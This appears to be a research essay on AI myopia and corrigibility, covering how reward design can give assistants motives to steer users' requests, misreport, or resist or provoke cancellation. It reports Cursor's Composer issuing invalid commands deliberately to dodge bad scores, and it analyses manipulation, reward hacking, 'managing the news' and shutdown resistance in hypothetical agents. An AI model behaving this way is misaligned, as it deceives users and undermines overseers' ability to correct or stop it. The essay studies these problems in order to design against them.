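The separation is clearest in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* by M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026). They take a detailed description of a photograph, hide between 1 and 15 of its details, and rewrite the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant may question a simulated user who knows the full description but answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes its own description, and its reward is the share of the hidden details that this description contains.

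The researchers fix those details before the conversation starts, so the assistant gains nothing by persuading the user that one of them doesn't matter. We can apply the same rule to case 2. If the score measured how much of the original forecast by category the user received, a single total would score badly even if the user was happy with it.

With a simulated user who answered every question, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, compared with 27.7% before training. When it asked no questions, it did no better than the original model, so the improvement came from asking questions rather than better guessing. M R and colleagues also ran 456 sessions with 76 people, who tried to reproduce a picture they could see. The trained assistant's images came closer to the target, and people answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, although the questions were longer.

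CollabLLM separates the two only in part. One term of its reward compares the final product with a reference answer for the hidden goal, such as the original article that the simulated user is trying to recreate. Talking this user into a shorter article would lower that term. The other terms don't depend on the goal: they penalise long conversations and reward ones that a judge model rates as engaging. A narrower request could help with both. The study with real participants had only their ratings and no reference answer, so someone who had settled for an easier document could be counted as a satisfied user.

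Naous, Boutilier and colleagues at Google Research (2026) reward satisfaction itself in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. They trained a simulated user on real chatbot conversations and taught it to rate each reply from 1 to 5 before writing its next message. They then trained a small assistant to maximise its average rating over the conversation. On tasks with checklists, the share of requirements the assistant met rose from 29% to 41%. This method worked about as well as training with a separate judge model and took less than half the computation.

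The simulated user has a general intent, which should keep it from drifting too far. But its rating measures how satisfied it is with the latest reply, not how closely it has kept to its original intent. If one reply leads it to ask for something easier, later ratings may rise and raise the average, as in case 1. The checklists would not reveal this, because they assess replies to tasks the researchers chose in advance.

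Using an average also affects the assistant's incentive to prolong or end the conversation. In case 1 without steering, a conversation that ends after the first answer averages 0.9, while one that continues to the difficult plan averages 0.7. An assistant that can influence when the user leaves would therefore gain if the user left early. If it maximised the total instead, it would gain from keeping the user there, since the longer conversation totals 1.4 and the shorter one 0.9.

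Fixing the goal in advance isn't always the right choice, because people often change their minds for good reasons, sometimes because of what the assistant has told them. M R and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had a stable target in front of them, while real preferences may be uncertain or still developing. A reward tied to the first version of a request could give an assistant a reason to hold the user to it, like the cooking robot that keeps a person away from onions.

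### When the feedback comes from real users

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a process that collects these reactions, converts them into rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. In a comparison of versions, the updated model drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Better code would reduce these messages, but so would anything else that makes users less likely to complain.

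Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. The developers noticed the behavior while monitoring the model and changed the reward, because its rate of editing would otherwise have dropped steeply. They do want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so they could not have identified the problem just by counting its questions.

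In another case, Composer's developers had been discarding training examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a bad score. The developers fixed this by counting these examples as failures. An agent can evidently learn to influence which episodes are used in training, as well as what happens in them.

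Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours at a time, and they are adapting the training to less frequent feedback. They see an advantage in this because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of one edit. But a single score will also reinforce many more actions, including any messages that changed what the user expected.

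### Memory and agents that keep working

Persistent memory weakens the usual reason for treating each conversation as a separate episode. In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a background process called "dreaming" that draws on many past conversations to build a memory for later ones. A reply can now affect later conversations through the assistant's memory as well as the user's.

Memory by itself doesn't lengthen the incentivized episode. If developers score each conversation separately and never let a later score reinforce an earlier reply, training gives the assistant no reason to set up easier conversations later, however much it remembers. An assistant without memory can still have a month-long incentivized episode, because its user remembers earlier conversations. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, assistants that kept nothing between conversations still affected where people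 wanted to take their problems.

Memory can make influence outlast the episode in which it was rewarded. Suppose the assistant in case 2 talks the user into a single total, and the memory process records that this user prefers totals. Next year the assistant may offer only a total without asking. The assistant gained nothing from this later effect when it narrowed the first request, but the user's later instruction has still changed.

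Episodes are harder to define for agents that work for days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI tests agents on errands that have a clear end, such as booking a class or ordering groceries. But in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI also promises that Dots will take on "ongoing responsibilities", such as watching for suitable apartments or looking for leads as a business grows, and the search for leads may never end.

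In the earlier example, the user asks for a report every Friday on the week's spending. Suppose each report scores 0.8, and a candid first report carries a 30% risk that the user cancels the rest, while a soothing one carries a 10% risk. If each report is its own episode, cancellation doesn't lower the score the agent is trying to maximize. If the same request is treated as one month-long episode of four reports, cancelling after the first loses 2.4, so lowering the risk by 20 percentage points raises the expected score by 0.48. The agent would give up more than half of its first report's score for that.

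In the Japanese version of its launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI writes that Dots continually learn from feedback. An agent can do this by keeping notes on what the user likes. This week's work can then affect next week's, but the notes add no reward for influencing later work. A developer can also train the underlying model on the feedback, in which case the length of the incentivized episode depends on how long the developer waits for feedback and which earlier actions the training reinforces.

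Dots are also supposed to help before anyone asks. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The agent has in effect written the instruction, and the user has accepted it. If training rewarded such an agent for getting its proposals approved and then carrying them out well, the agent could do best by proposing easy tasks and not mentioning difficult ones. A shorter episode would not fix this, because even an episode with a single proposal includes the choice of what to propose.

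A long-running agent doesn't necessarily need long episodes. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares only about the immediate rating of the next steps it suggests. It could still help someone legally make a billion dollars within a year, if that person can recognise good steps. Similarly, a developer could score a month's work on someone's finances one week at a time. Carlsmith expects that people may train AI systems with long-term goals anyway, partly because training directly on long-term results might work better. CollabLLM did better than training that rewarded single replies, which is a small piece of evidence that it does.

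## Does an agent that cares only about its current instruction leave later ones alone?

Per-instruction myopia puts the boundary around a request instead of a stretch of time. Suppose S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on are the scores for a user's successive instructions. While the agent carries out instruction k, it chooses

a* = argmaxₐ E[Sₖ | a]

where E[Sₖ | a] is the score it expects for that instruction if it takes action a. The scores for all other instructions drop out. The formula has no discount factor and no deadline, so a result that takes eleven months counts as much as one that takes a minute. "Keep my accounts in order this year" is one instruction, and an agent that cares only about this instruction will still plan in January for December.

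In case 1, one instruction is to explain the overspending and the next is to make the monthly plan. The difficulty of the plan affects only S₂, so the agent explains the overspending plainly, as it does when each instruction has its own episode. Case 4 is unchanged.

A later instruction can still matter to the agent if it interferes with the current one. Suppose the agent is three days into sorting the bank statements, and stopping to write a letter to the landlord would lower its score for the sorting. The agent gives no weight to how easy the letter would be to write, but it has a control incentive over whether the user asks for one.

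### Two readings of "the current instruction"

Whether the agent narrows a request depends on what counts as the current instruction after the user has changed it. On a fixed reading, the agent aims for what the user meant when they first gave the instruction. On a moving reading, it aims for whatever the user is asking for by the end. This distinction and the numbers that follow are our own.

In case 2, suppose the single total scores only 0.2 on the original request for a full forecast. An agent with the fixed reading attempts the full forecast and scores 0.6, while an agent with the moving reading asks the leading question and scores 1.0.

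Suppose the user asks for a table of last year's spending, and the assistant can't tell whether they meant the joint account alone or both accounts. A table scores 0.9 if it covers the right accounts and 0.3 if it doesn't, so guessing scores 0.6 on average. The assistant could honestly ask which accounts the user meant, or it could ask a leading question: "The joint account is enough, isn't it?" The user would agree to the leading question, and the resulting table would be so simple that it would score 1.0 if the joint account is all they want.

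| What the assistant does | Fixed reading | Moving reading |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the full forecast | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks a leading question, then gives a total | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Guesses which accounts to include | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks openly which accounts to include | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Suggests that the joint account is enough | 0.65 | 1.0 |

Under both readings, the agent does better by asking the open question than by guessing, but the open question beats the leading one only under the fixed reading. That holds only if the fixed target is what the user meant and not just the words they used. The words "a table of last year's spending" fit either choice of accounts, so an agent that aimed only to satisfy the words would gain nothing by asking.

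The fixed reading, like a reward tied to the first version of a request, gives the agent a reason to hold the user to that version even when the user has a good reason to change their mind. The moving reading lets the user change the request but gives the agent a reason to encourage changes that make its work easier and discourage those that make it harder.

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd (2024) compares the ideal agent to a good employee. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people across the full range of mental work.) When asked for a report, such an employee says which report they will prepare and when, in case the boss meant something else. They don't obsessively pursue their own interpretation of the last instruction, and they avoid plans that would make new instructions hard to follow.

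Another possibility is to let the user change the instruction, but judge the agent's influence on that change by the standards the user held beforehand. Steven Byrnes proposes something similar in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), building on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski. An agent that maximises a person's eventual verdict has a reason to deceive or manipulate that person. If the agent instead evaluates its plans by the person's present judgement, a plan to brainwash them scores badly because they object to it now. In case 2, the user who wants a full forecast would probably object to a leading question but not to changing their mind after seeing the figures.

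Byrnes illustrates this with Alex, who admires an honest man called Hugh and takes pride in being honest too. Tricking Hugh into believing that Alex is honest might win Hugh's approval later. But while making the plan, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it, which counts against the plan. Byrnes offers this as evidence that a mind can work this way, but says he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe design.

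No person could check every plan an agent considers, so the agent would need a learned stand-in for the user's judgement. The stand-in may be wrong, and it may be unable to judge ideas that the user doesn't understand. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes another problem with judging an action from a state of mind that the action hasn't affected. The judge needs information about the action, and any information changes the judge's state of mind.

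### The motive to prevent cancellation

Per-instruction myopia does not change case 3, because the expected scores of 0.63 for honest reports and 0.76 for cheerful ones both depend only on the current instruction.

The first problem in Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* is that an agent whose goal is to do what it is told may still resist being told to stop. If training teaches the agent to fulfill the last instruction it received, a new instruction or a shutdown prevents it from succeeding. Herd adapts an old line about robots: you can't fetch the coffee if someone changes your goal to anything else. A capable agent whose top priority is the coffee would therefore resist the change.

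Instructions that take longer to carry out strengthen this motive. If a user has a 3% chance of cancelling "keep my accounts in order" in any month, the chance of cancellation over a year is about 31%. The agent has twelve months to reduce that chance, and could do so by sending cheerful reports or making itself hard to replace.

### Scoring a cancelled job as neutral

An obvious remedy is to give the agent some credit when the user cancels. If a cancelled job scores c instead of 0, the two kinds of report in case 3 are worth

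honest: 0.63 + 0.3c

cheerful: 0.76 + 0.1c

Honest reports score higher when c is above 0.65. If the assistant finds a subtler way to mislead the user that lowers its score by only 0.01 instead of 0.05, c must be above 0.85. Setting c at 1.0 gives the assistant a motive to cause cancellation. A gloomy report that lowers its score by 0.01 and raises the chance of cancellation to 60% then has an expected score of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for an honest one. Only a value of exactly 0.9, the score for finishing the job, removes the motives to prevent and to cause cancellation, however little the manipulation lowers the score.

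Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove the general version of this with a shutdown button. Their agent acts once, its programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If the agent gets too little utility from shutting down, it will take an available action that makes a press less likely, even if it gives up some utility by doing so. If it gets too much, it will give up some utility to get its programmers to press the button, and might do harm deliberately to alarm them.

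A constant reward for being cancelled is also likely to become wrong as the work goes on. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery, which gives it more to lose by being shut down. Similarly, if the reward is 0.9 and the assistant finds on the second day that the statements are unusually tidy, it may expect to score 1.0 by finishing and so have a reason to prevent cancellation. If it finds that half of them are missing and expects 0.5, it has a reason to get the user to cancel.

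The technique of utility indifference adjusts the payment automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced it for an AI that people are ready to destroy with explosives if it turns against them. An intelligent AI would try to take control of the detonator first. Armstrong's proposal changes the AI's utility in every possible world where the explosives go off:

new utility = old utility − average with the explosion + average without it

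Both averages cover only worlds with the same history up to that moment. The AI then expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off, and Armstrong proves that its earlier decisions don't depend on how likely the explosion is. Armstrong preferred to tie the explosion to something like a quantum measurement, because its probability would stay fixed. But the agent's own reports can change the probability that a user decides to cancel.

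Soares and colleagues apply the technique to a decision that the agent can influence. When the programmers press the button, the agent gets a correction that depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[normal score | no press, a] − E[shutdown score | press, a]

The first term compensates the agent for the reward it would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the reward it expects from shutting down. In case 3, the honest reports are then worth 0.9 whether or not the user cancels, and the cheerful ones are worth 0.85. The agent won't give up any reward merely to change the chance of cancellation.

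### What goes wrong with indifference

An indifferent agent behaves before any cancellation as if cancellation could not happen. Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show how this creates a new motive to cause cancellation. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news".

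The same thing can happen with the bank statements. Suppose they are equally likely to be complete, which allows a score of 1.0, or full of gaps, which allows only 0.4, so the assistant expects 0.7 on average. It could tell the user at the start, "If I find gaps, it's best to drop the whole job." If the user follows this advice, only jobs with complete statements continue, and the correction raises the value of cancelled jobs to 1.0 as well. The assistant gains 0.3 by giving this advice, but the user gets nothing when they most need help.

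Developers may create a similar incentive by leaving cancelled jobs out of the training data, because those jobs then count neither for nor against the agent's behaviour. Cursor's coding agent exploited a similar gap by issuing invalid commands. The comparison is ours, but it suggests that an agent doesn't need to be especially intelligent to manage the news.

Soares and colleagues think that reasoning about what would have happened in the same circumstances might fix this problem, but they leave the details to later work. In our example, a cancelled job with gaps would be worth 0.4, the score it would have received if the user had let it continue, so the assistant would gain nothing by giving the advice.

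They consider another problem harder to fix. An agent about to start a construction project writes software to control the heavy machinery. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the agent's shutdown button, but it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to do so, because the correction fully compensates it for any harm the machines do after a press. By the same reasoning, our assistant would make no effort to keep a "cancel" button working, or to tell the user about problems that might make them want to press it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists as a requirement that the AI want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself, and the formula doesn't achieve this.

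*Corrigibility Transformation* offers a more recent answer. It splits each action into two versions, one that accepts updates to the agent's goal and one that refuses them at no cost. The agent scores either version by the value it predicts for the version that refuses, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

score = predicted value if the agent refuses updates + δ if it accepts them

The agent maximises this score one step at a time, with a discount factor of zero. We can apply the method to case 3 by treating a cancellation as an update. If the assistant could refuse it freely, the honest reports would lead to 0.9 and the cheerful ones to 0.85. With a bonus of 0.01 for accepting, the best option is to report honestly and accept the cancellation, for a total of 0.91. Since the prediction assumes the cancellation never takes effect, arranging to be cancelled when the job goes badly shouldn't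 help either.

In its conference version, *Corrigibility Transformation* claims that its method works for nearly any goal without reducing performance. But the new goal keeps the original goal's other incentives. If the predicted value covers the user's satisfaction over many instructions, steering in case 1 still increases that value. The method would therefore complement per-instruction myopia, which removes case 1 but leaves case 3.

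### Valuing the next instruction

Herd suggests making the agent value the next instruction more than the present one, perhaps by telling it with every request that accepting future commands comes first. An assistant with this priority would have no reason to finish the bank statements against the user's wishes. But Herd points out that it might refuse to shut down, because then it couldn't follow the next instruction. Herd therefore proposes a ranked list of goals: shut down when told to, stay open to new instructions, and only then carry out the latest one. Herd calls this a clumsy hack but notes that current language models can rank several goals fairly well.

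This remedy can bring back the problem in case 1. If the agent gives weight w to how well it satisfies the next instruction, w works like the discount factor in case 1, so the agent steers whenever w is above 0.2. An agent that puts the next instruction ahead of the current one has a weight above 1. Herd recognises part of this danger. In the 2024 post, Herd wants the agent to follow past, present and future instructions, but warns that an agent that took this goal to an extreme might manipulate the user into situations it prefers.

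We think the agent can avoid this if it values being ready to accept the next instruction but not how well it later carries that instruction out. In case 1, the user is equally free to ask for the difficult plan or the easy list, so neither answer has an advantage. Training this readiness would be hard because it concerns requests that nobody has made, and developers can measure a finished task more easily.

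Paul Christiano (2017), in a post also called *Corrigibility*, starts from the user's preferences instead of the task. An "act-based" agent considers what the user wants in the short term, which normally includes the agent stopping when the user presses the off button. The agent stops because the user prefers it to, so it doesn't need carefully balanced rewards. Christiano thinks even a rough model of people is enough to predict that they want the agent to stop when they press the button and don't want it to lie to them.

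Arbital lists three kinds of act-based agent: one that does what the user would most approve of, one that does what the user would tell it to do, and one that does what the user would prefer. All three treat an instruction as evidence about what to do. In Arbital's example, a user says "paint all the cars pink", and the AI learns something about which individual steps the user would approve of. Painting every car is one consideration among several. If the user cancels the job, the evidence about what to do next changes, and the agent has no separate goal of pink cars to defend.

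Act-based agents are closer to per-step myopia with an overseer than to per-instruction myopia, and they have the same main drawback. According to Arbital's *Act based agents*, they have only as much foresight as the user. Whether they leave later instructions alone also depends on which of the user's preferences count. An agent that aims at the preferences the user will have after reading its report has a reason to change them, as does an agent that follows the moving reading of an instruction.

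### Goals about the world, experience and output

Evan Hubinger makes a distinction that explains why a limit on the unit of work doesn't remove the motive in case 3. An agent's goal can be about the state of the world, about the agent's own experience, or about its output. For the bank statements, the goals might be:

- World: the user's statements end up in order.
- Experience: the agent receives a message that gives the job a high score.
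- Output: the agent's present report matches what a careful bookkeeper would write.

If the agent's goal is about the world, it has a reason to prevent cancellation, because cancellation would leave the statements unsorted. If its goal is about its own experience, it has the same reason, because the message would never arrive. Hubinger adds that such an agent might gather resources to run simulations of itself having the experience it wants. If its goal is about its output, the agent tries to match what a careful bookkeeper would write, so it reports the problems if the bookkeeper would. Nothing the user does after reading the report can change how well it matches.

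"Output" has to mean the text that the agent's program produces, not the computer memory that holds it, since a goal about the contents of memory would be another goal about the world. It also has to mean only the present output. Suppose the agent's goal is for all its outputs this week, including Friday's finished table, to match the bookkeeper's. If the user cancels on Wednesday, the agent never produces the table, so it again has a motive to prevent cancellation. We infer from this example that a goal about output removes case 3 only when combined with per-step myopia, and that an agent that cares about a whole week-long instruction still has the problem.

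Demski worried that this distinction might not exclude anything. We can turn any goal about the world into a goal about outputs by assigning each output its expected value under the original goal. In case 3, an honest report would be worth 0.63 under the new goal and a cheerful one 0.76. The new goal is formally about reports, but an agent pursuing it would still write the cheerful one.

Hubinger agreed. His requirement was that the value assigned to an output must not depend on what the output causes, and he didn't think allowing only simple functions of the output was the right test. A goal fails this requirement if someone would have to predict the user's reaction to calculate the value. Demski's converted goal fails and the bookkeeper goal passes. An overseer's approval can also fail, because if the overseer rates each report by how likely the job is to reach completion, the agent again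 scores higher for being cheerful.

*A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (Hubinger, 2021) builds on this idea with an agent whose goal is only about its own action. Such a goal requires a stable dividing line between the agent and its environment. The agent might aim to match what an idealised person would do if they could consult many copies of themselves. It may reason about the distant future to work out what that person would do, but it doesn't choose actions for their effects. It gains nothing by taking over more computers to match the person better, because that would improve only its later actions.

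Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a plan can't reliably produce chosen effects over a long period unless something has reasoned about those effects, and that this reasoning is dangerous whatever kind of system does it. Hubinger agreed that the agent must be able to reason this way, but maintained that it could do so purely to match the target it copies. Another commenter, dxu, pointed out that an agent that copies someone deceptive will also deceive. Hubinger answered that the target should be someone who wouldn't. Yudkowsky also expected imperfect copies to become dangerous when developers used them for very large amounts of work.

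For an assistant, dxu's point seems the most pressing. Human bookkeepers sometimes soften bad news to keep a client. An agent that matched what they say would soften it too, even though it had no motive of its own to keep the job. Since its goal is to match their words, it also would not care whether the user's statements end up in order.

### Where does one instruction end?

All of this assumes that we can tell one instruction from the next. Arbital's *Act based agents* raises a similar question about what makes a preference "narrow". A chess player may prefer a particular move, not losing a bishop, winning the game, earning respect for their team, or living a fulfilling life. It's unclear where along this scale a preference stops being narrow. Requests vary in the same way, from "add the rent" to "help me with money".

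The problem is most serious for standing instructions. In case 1, the explanation and the plan were separate requests. If the user had begun with "help me with my household money this year", both would belong to one instruction, so the agent would add their scores and therefore steer. Per-instruction myopia gives no protection within a request this broad. It also gives none if a developer attaches "satisfy all the user's future requests" to every prompt, because the current instruction then contains all the later ones.

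Corrections are also hard to classify. A user who points out that the rent is missing from the table may be continuing the first instruction or giving a new one. If the correction is part of the first instruction and the agent is scored on whether the final table is correct, it has a reason to get the table right. If it is instead scored only on the user's satisfaction, it may score higher when the user doesn't notice the missing rent. If the correction is a new instruction, the agent has no reason to make the first table easy to correct, and it may resist the correction as a threat to the task it was doing.

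Tasks can also overlap. If the user asks for a letter while the assistant is sorting statements, the assistant has two current instructions. If it cares only about the one it is working on, it has a reason to keep the user from switching it to the other. If it cares about the sum of its scores on both tasks, it can trade one against the other, for instance by persuading the user to accept a short letter so that it has more time for the statements. Neither objective gives the assistant a reason to tell the user that the tasks conflict.

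When an agent delegates a subtask, the limit on its own goal doesn't automatically carry over to the agent it uses. *Some subtypes of taskishness / corrigibility* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants ten paperclips today. It can build a successor that makes ten today and shuts down, or one that makes ten every day forever. Because the agent cares only about today, it has no reason to prefer the first, and it might choose the second because it is simpler. An assistant could likewise set up a bookkeeping program to finish this year's accounts and leave it running. If the program's goal were to keep the user satisfied indefinitely, it would have the incentive described in case 1, even though the assistant that built it did not.

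Soares and colleagues therefore require an agent to create only agents that also obey shutdown commands. *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that this doesn't have to be part of corrigibility, and that developers can handle it better by changing the agent's end goals directly. The requirement seems useful in practice for a user who wants to cancel. If each helper cares only about its own subtask, it has the motive of case 3 against the assistant that assigned the subtask, and the user's cancellation has to get past every helper in the chain.

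Many copies of one assistant may serve the same user at once. Suppose one copy explains last year's overspending and another will write the spending plan. The first copy's score doesn't depend on the second's work, so it has no more reason to influence the user's request for a plan than a single agent would. But if the developers give every copy the goal that this user's instructions go well, each copy has a reason to steer the user toward requests that are easier for any of them to carry out. Even copies that care only about their own tasks can conflict if they need the same files, or the user's attention on the same evening, because each then has a reason to persuade the user that the other's task can wait.

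## What does partial agency add to limits on time?

The limits in the previous sections depend on when a result arrives or which request it belongs to. Partial agency depends instead on how an action produces the result. A weather forecaster, for example, changes the forecast to match the weather but doesn't try to change the weather. In *Partial Agency*, Demski also gives the example of an agent that respects its off button or avoids manipulating people. Such an agent could care about a user's whole future without trying to shape the user's later instructions to get a higher score.

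### One score, two channels

We can write an agent's score as a function of two arguments,

score = f(a, y(a))

where a is the action and y(a) is some part of the world that the action influences, such as the user's next request. The action affects the score directly through the first argument and indirectly through the second. A full agent takes both effects into account. A partial agent treats the second argument as fixed at some value y* and chooses

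a* = argmaxₐ f(a, y*)

The agent settles on an action a* only when y*, the value it took as fixed, equals y(a*), the value that action produces.

Demski takes this form from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If the other driver knows how often you go straight, you can make them swerve more by going straight more often. The definition of equilibrium leaves out this benefit because it holds the other driver's strategy fixed.

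In machine learning, a stop-gradient has the same effect. It leaves a number unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. For example, the slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, but JAX, a machine learning library, computes it as 0 if the programmer puts a stop-gradient on x. A stop-gradient on y(a) lets training adjust the action for its direct effect on the score but not for its effect through y.

### A forecast that changes its own outcome

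Suppose a user asks how likely they are to keep to their budget this month, and a confident forecast encourages them. If the assistant reports a probability p, the user succeeds with probability q = 0.2 + 0.5p. The assistant's penalty is the squared error of its forecast, which on average comes to

penalty = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second how uncertain the outcome is.

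| Report | True chance | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A full agent reports 0%, which is false but discourages the user and so makes the outcome easier to predict. A partial agent treats the true chance, q, as fixed, so its best report is q. If it starts by reporting 100%, the true chance is 70%, so it reports 70% next. That lowers the chance to 55%, and its reports keep falling until they settle at 40%.

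A discount factor of zero would not prevent the false report, because the assistant receives only one score and can raise it by influencing the user beforehand. A limit on channels can therefore remove a kind of influence that per-step myopia does not.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest forecasts earn the best expected score as long as they don't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts have no such effect, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that when forecasts do affect the outcome, proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

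Better scoring rules help only in simple cases. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after the forecaster makes it, like the 40% above. For yes-or-no questions, when the forecast's influence is bounded, they can design rules that bring the best report as close to a fixed point as they like. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, and a user's next request can take far more than two forms.

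A stop-gradient changes how the agent optimises its score, but not the scoring rule. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, prove that a forecaster with a stop-gradient can settle only on fixed points. They think a model might learn to reason this way from training on historical data, because it can't influence data that already exist and so never learns to gain by influencing what it predicts.

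Whether training on live users has the same result depends on how developers calculate the update. If they wait for the outcome and then adjust the report to fit it, the update doesn't reward the report for influencing the outcome. But policy-gradient training reinforces whichever reports score well. Treutlein and Hudson point out that this rewards influencing the outcome as well as matching it, so in our example it would teach the assistant to report 0%. They also warn that if developers search for the learning method with the lowest total error, the search will favour methods without a stop-gradient. Krueger and colleagues studied this outer-loop problem.

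### Choosing among self-fulfilling predictions

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that "somehow brings about its own truth". Some questions have several such predictions. Suppose a more suggestible user succeeds 5% of the time if the assistant predicts 5%, and 60% of the time if it predicts 60%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average penalty is about 0.05 for the first and 0.24 for the second. An agent that cares only about its present score therefore prefers to predict 5%.

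A forecaster with a stop-gradient might settle on either fixed point, depending on where it starts and how it searches, not on which scores better. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than choosing the fixed point that best serves a possibly harmful goal. They don't consider it safe in general, because the forecaster may still influence the world while it searches, and the fixed point it finds may be bad. They think the safest forecasters would predict only things they can't influence.

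An assistant that suggests the user's next request makes predictions of this kind. After explaining the overspending, it might show a button for "Make a monthly plan" or "List my subscriptions", and a user in a hurry might click whichever appears. A stop-gradient removes the assistant's reason to prefer the more predictable request. But the button still influences the user, and if the assistant learns from the clicks, it can keep suggesting its first guess until the user chooses it out of habit.

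### Demski's definition of myopia

Demski's formal definition of myopia, from later in 2019, gives each decision its own set of weights. When the agent makes decision n, it maximises

Σᵢ fₙ(i) rᵢ

where rᵢ is the i-th reward and fₙ(i) is how much decision n values it. In what Demski calls absolute myopia, fₙ(i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise, so each decision counts only its own reward. This is per-step myopia. For per-episode myopia, the weight is 1 for every reward in the same episode as the decision and 0 for the rest.

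Demski suggests calling an agent myopic if its weights depend on which decision it is making, in a way that no single set of weights could reproduce. Such an agent is dynamically inconsistent because its decisions at different times pursue different goals. In case 1, an absolutely myopic agent answers the first request plainly because only the first score counts. By the second request, only the second score counts, and the agent would have been better off if it had steered the user earlier.

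Agents that look far ahead can be inconsistent too. Suppose an agent divides each reward by one plus the delay in steps, and can choose a reward of 1 at step 10 or 1.5 at step 11. At step 0 these are worth about 0.09 and 0.125, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. At step 10 they are worth 1 and 0.75, so it takes the smaller one. Strotz's consumers abandoned their plans for a similar reason.

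An agent with an ordinary discount factor of 0.5 doesn't change its mind like this, because the later reward is always worth three quarters of the earlier one. By Demski's definition, neither this agent nor one with a discount factor of 0.01 is myopic. But both would steer the user for a large enough later gain, so dynamic consistency doesn't protect the user's instructions.

The definition also can't describe a stop-gradient, because it attaches weights to rewards and not to the ways the agent obtains them. The budget example has only one reward, and the agents that report 0% and 40% both give it full weight. They differ only in which of their effects they take into account. Demski acknowledged this gap and tried a broader definition, under which a myopic agent refuses some changes that would increase certain rewards without reducing any others. But this describes only what the agent fails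 to do, and Demski found it unsatisfying.

### Independent data do not make an agent myopic

Rohin Shah suggested a simpler explanation of partial agency in the comments on Demski's post. Learning algorithms usually treat their examples as independent, so they can't credit an answer for changing a later question. Demski first agreed, but later called independence "a red herring".

An assistant might not try to influence later questions either because the questions are independent, which is a property of the data, or because the assistant is myopic, which is a property of the agent. If every question comes from a different stranger, even a far-sighted assistant gains nothing by influencing later ones. If the same user returns for a year, the questions are not independent and an assistant could gain by influencing them, but a myopic assistant doesn't pursue that gain.

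Demski's counterexample is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of predicting a sequence that weights every computable hypothesis by how well it has predicted so far. It doesn't assume independence, yet Demski argues that it won't systematically learn to manipulate what it predicts. Suppose one hypothesis makes a poor prediction now to make the next item easy to predict. Another hypothesis predicts well now and also benefits from the easy item. Demski calls the second a parasite, because it shares the benefit of the manipulation without losing weight for a poor prediction.

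The scores from case 1 illustrate this if we treat them as the probabilities each hypothesis gave to what happened. The manipulator gets 0.8 and then 1.0, and the parasite gets 0.9 and then 1.0. The manipulator's weight relative to the parasite's falls by a ninth each round, and after ten rounds it is 31% of its starting value. Eventually the manipulator has too little weight to affect the overall prediction, and the manipulation stops.

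The argument holds only if the manipulator and the parasite get equal credit for the easy item. It fails under reinforcement learning that passes later rewards back to earlier actions, because the manipulator then gets extra credit for having made the item easy. Demski notes that it also fails if a single planning process inside the model handles both steps, because then no parasite can do the second step equally well.

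### Cutting the path to the next instruction

The method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* applies this idea to agents that plan over many steps. The designers mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. They also choose a default action ā. The agent then maximises

U(a, z(ā))

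where U is its total future score, a is its action, and z(ā) is what the delicate part would have been after the default action. The agent gets credit for everything else that its action causes.

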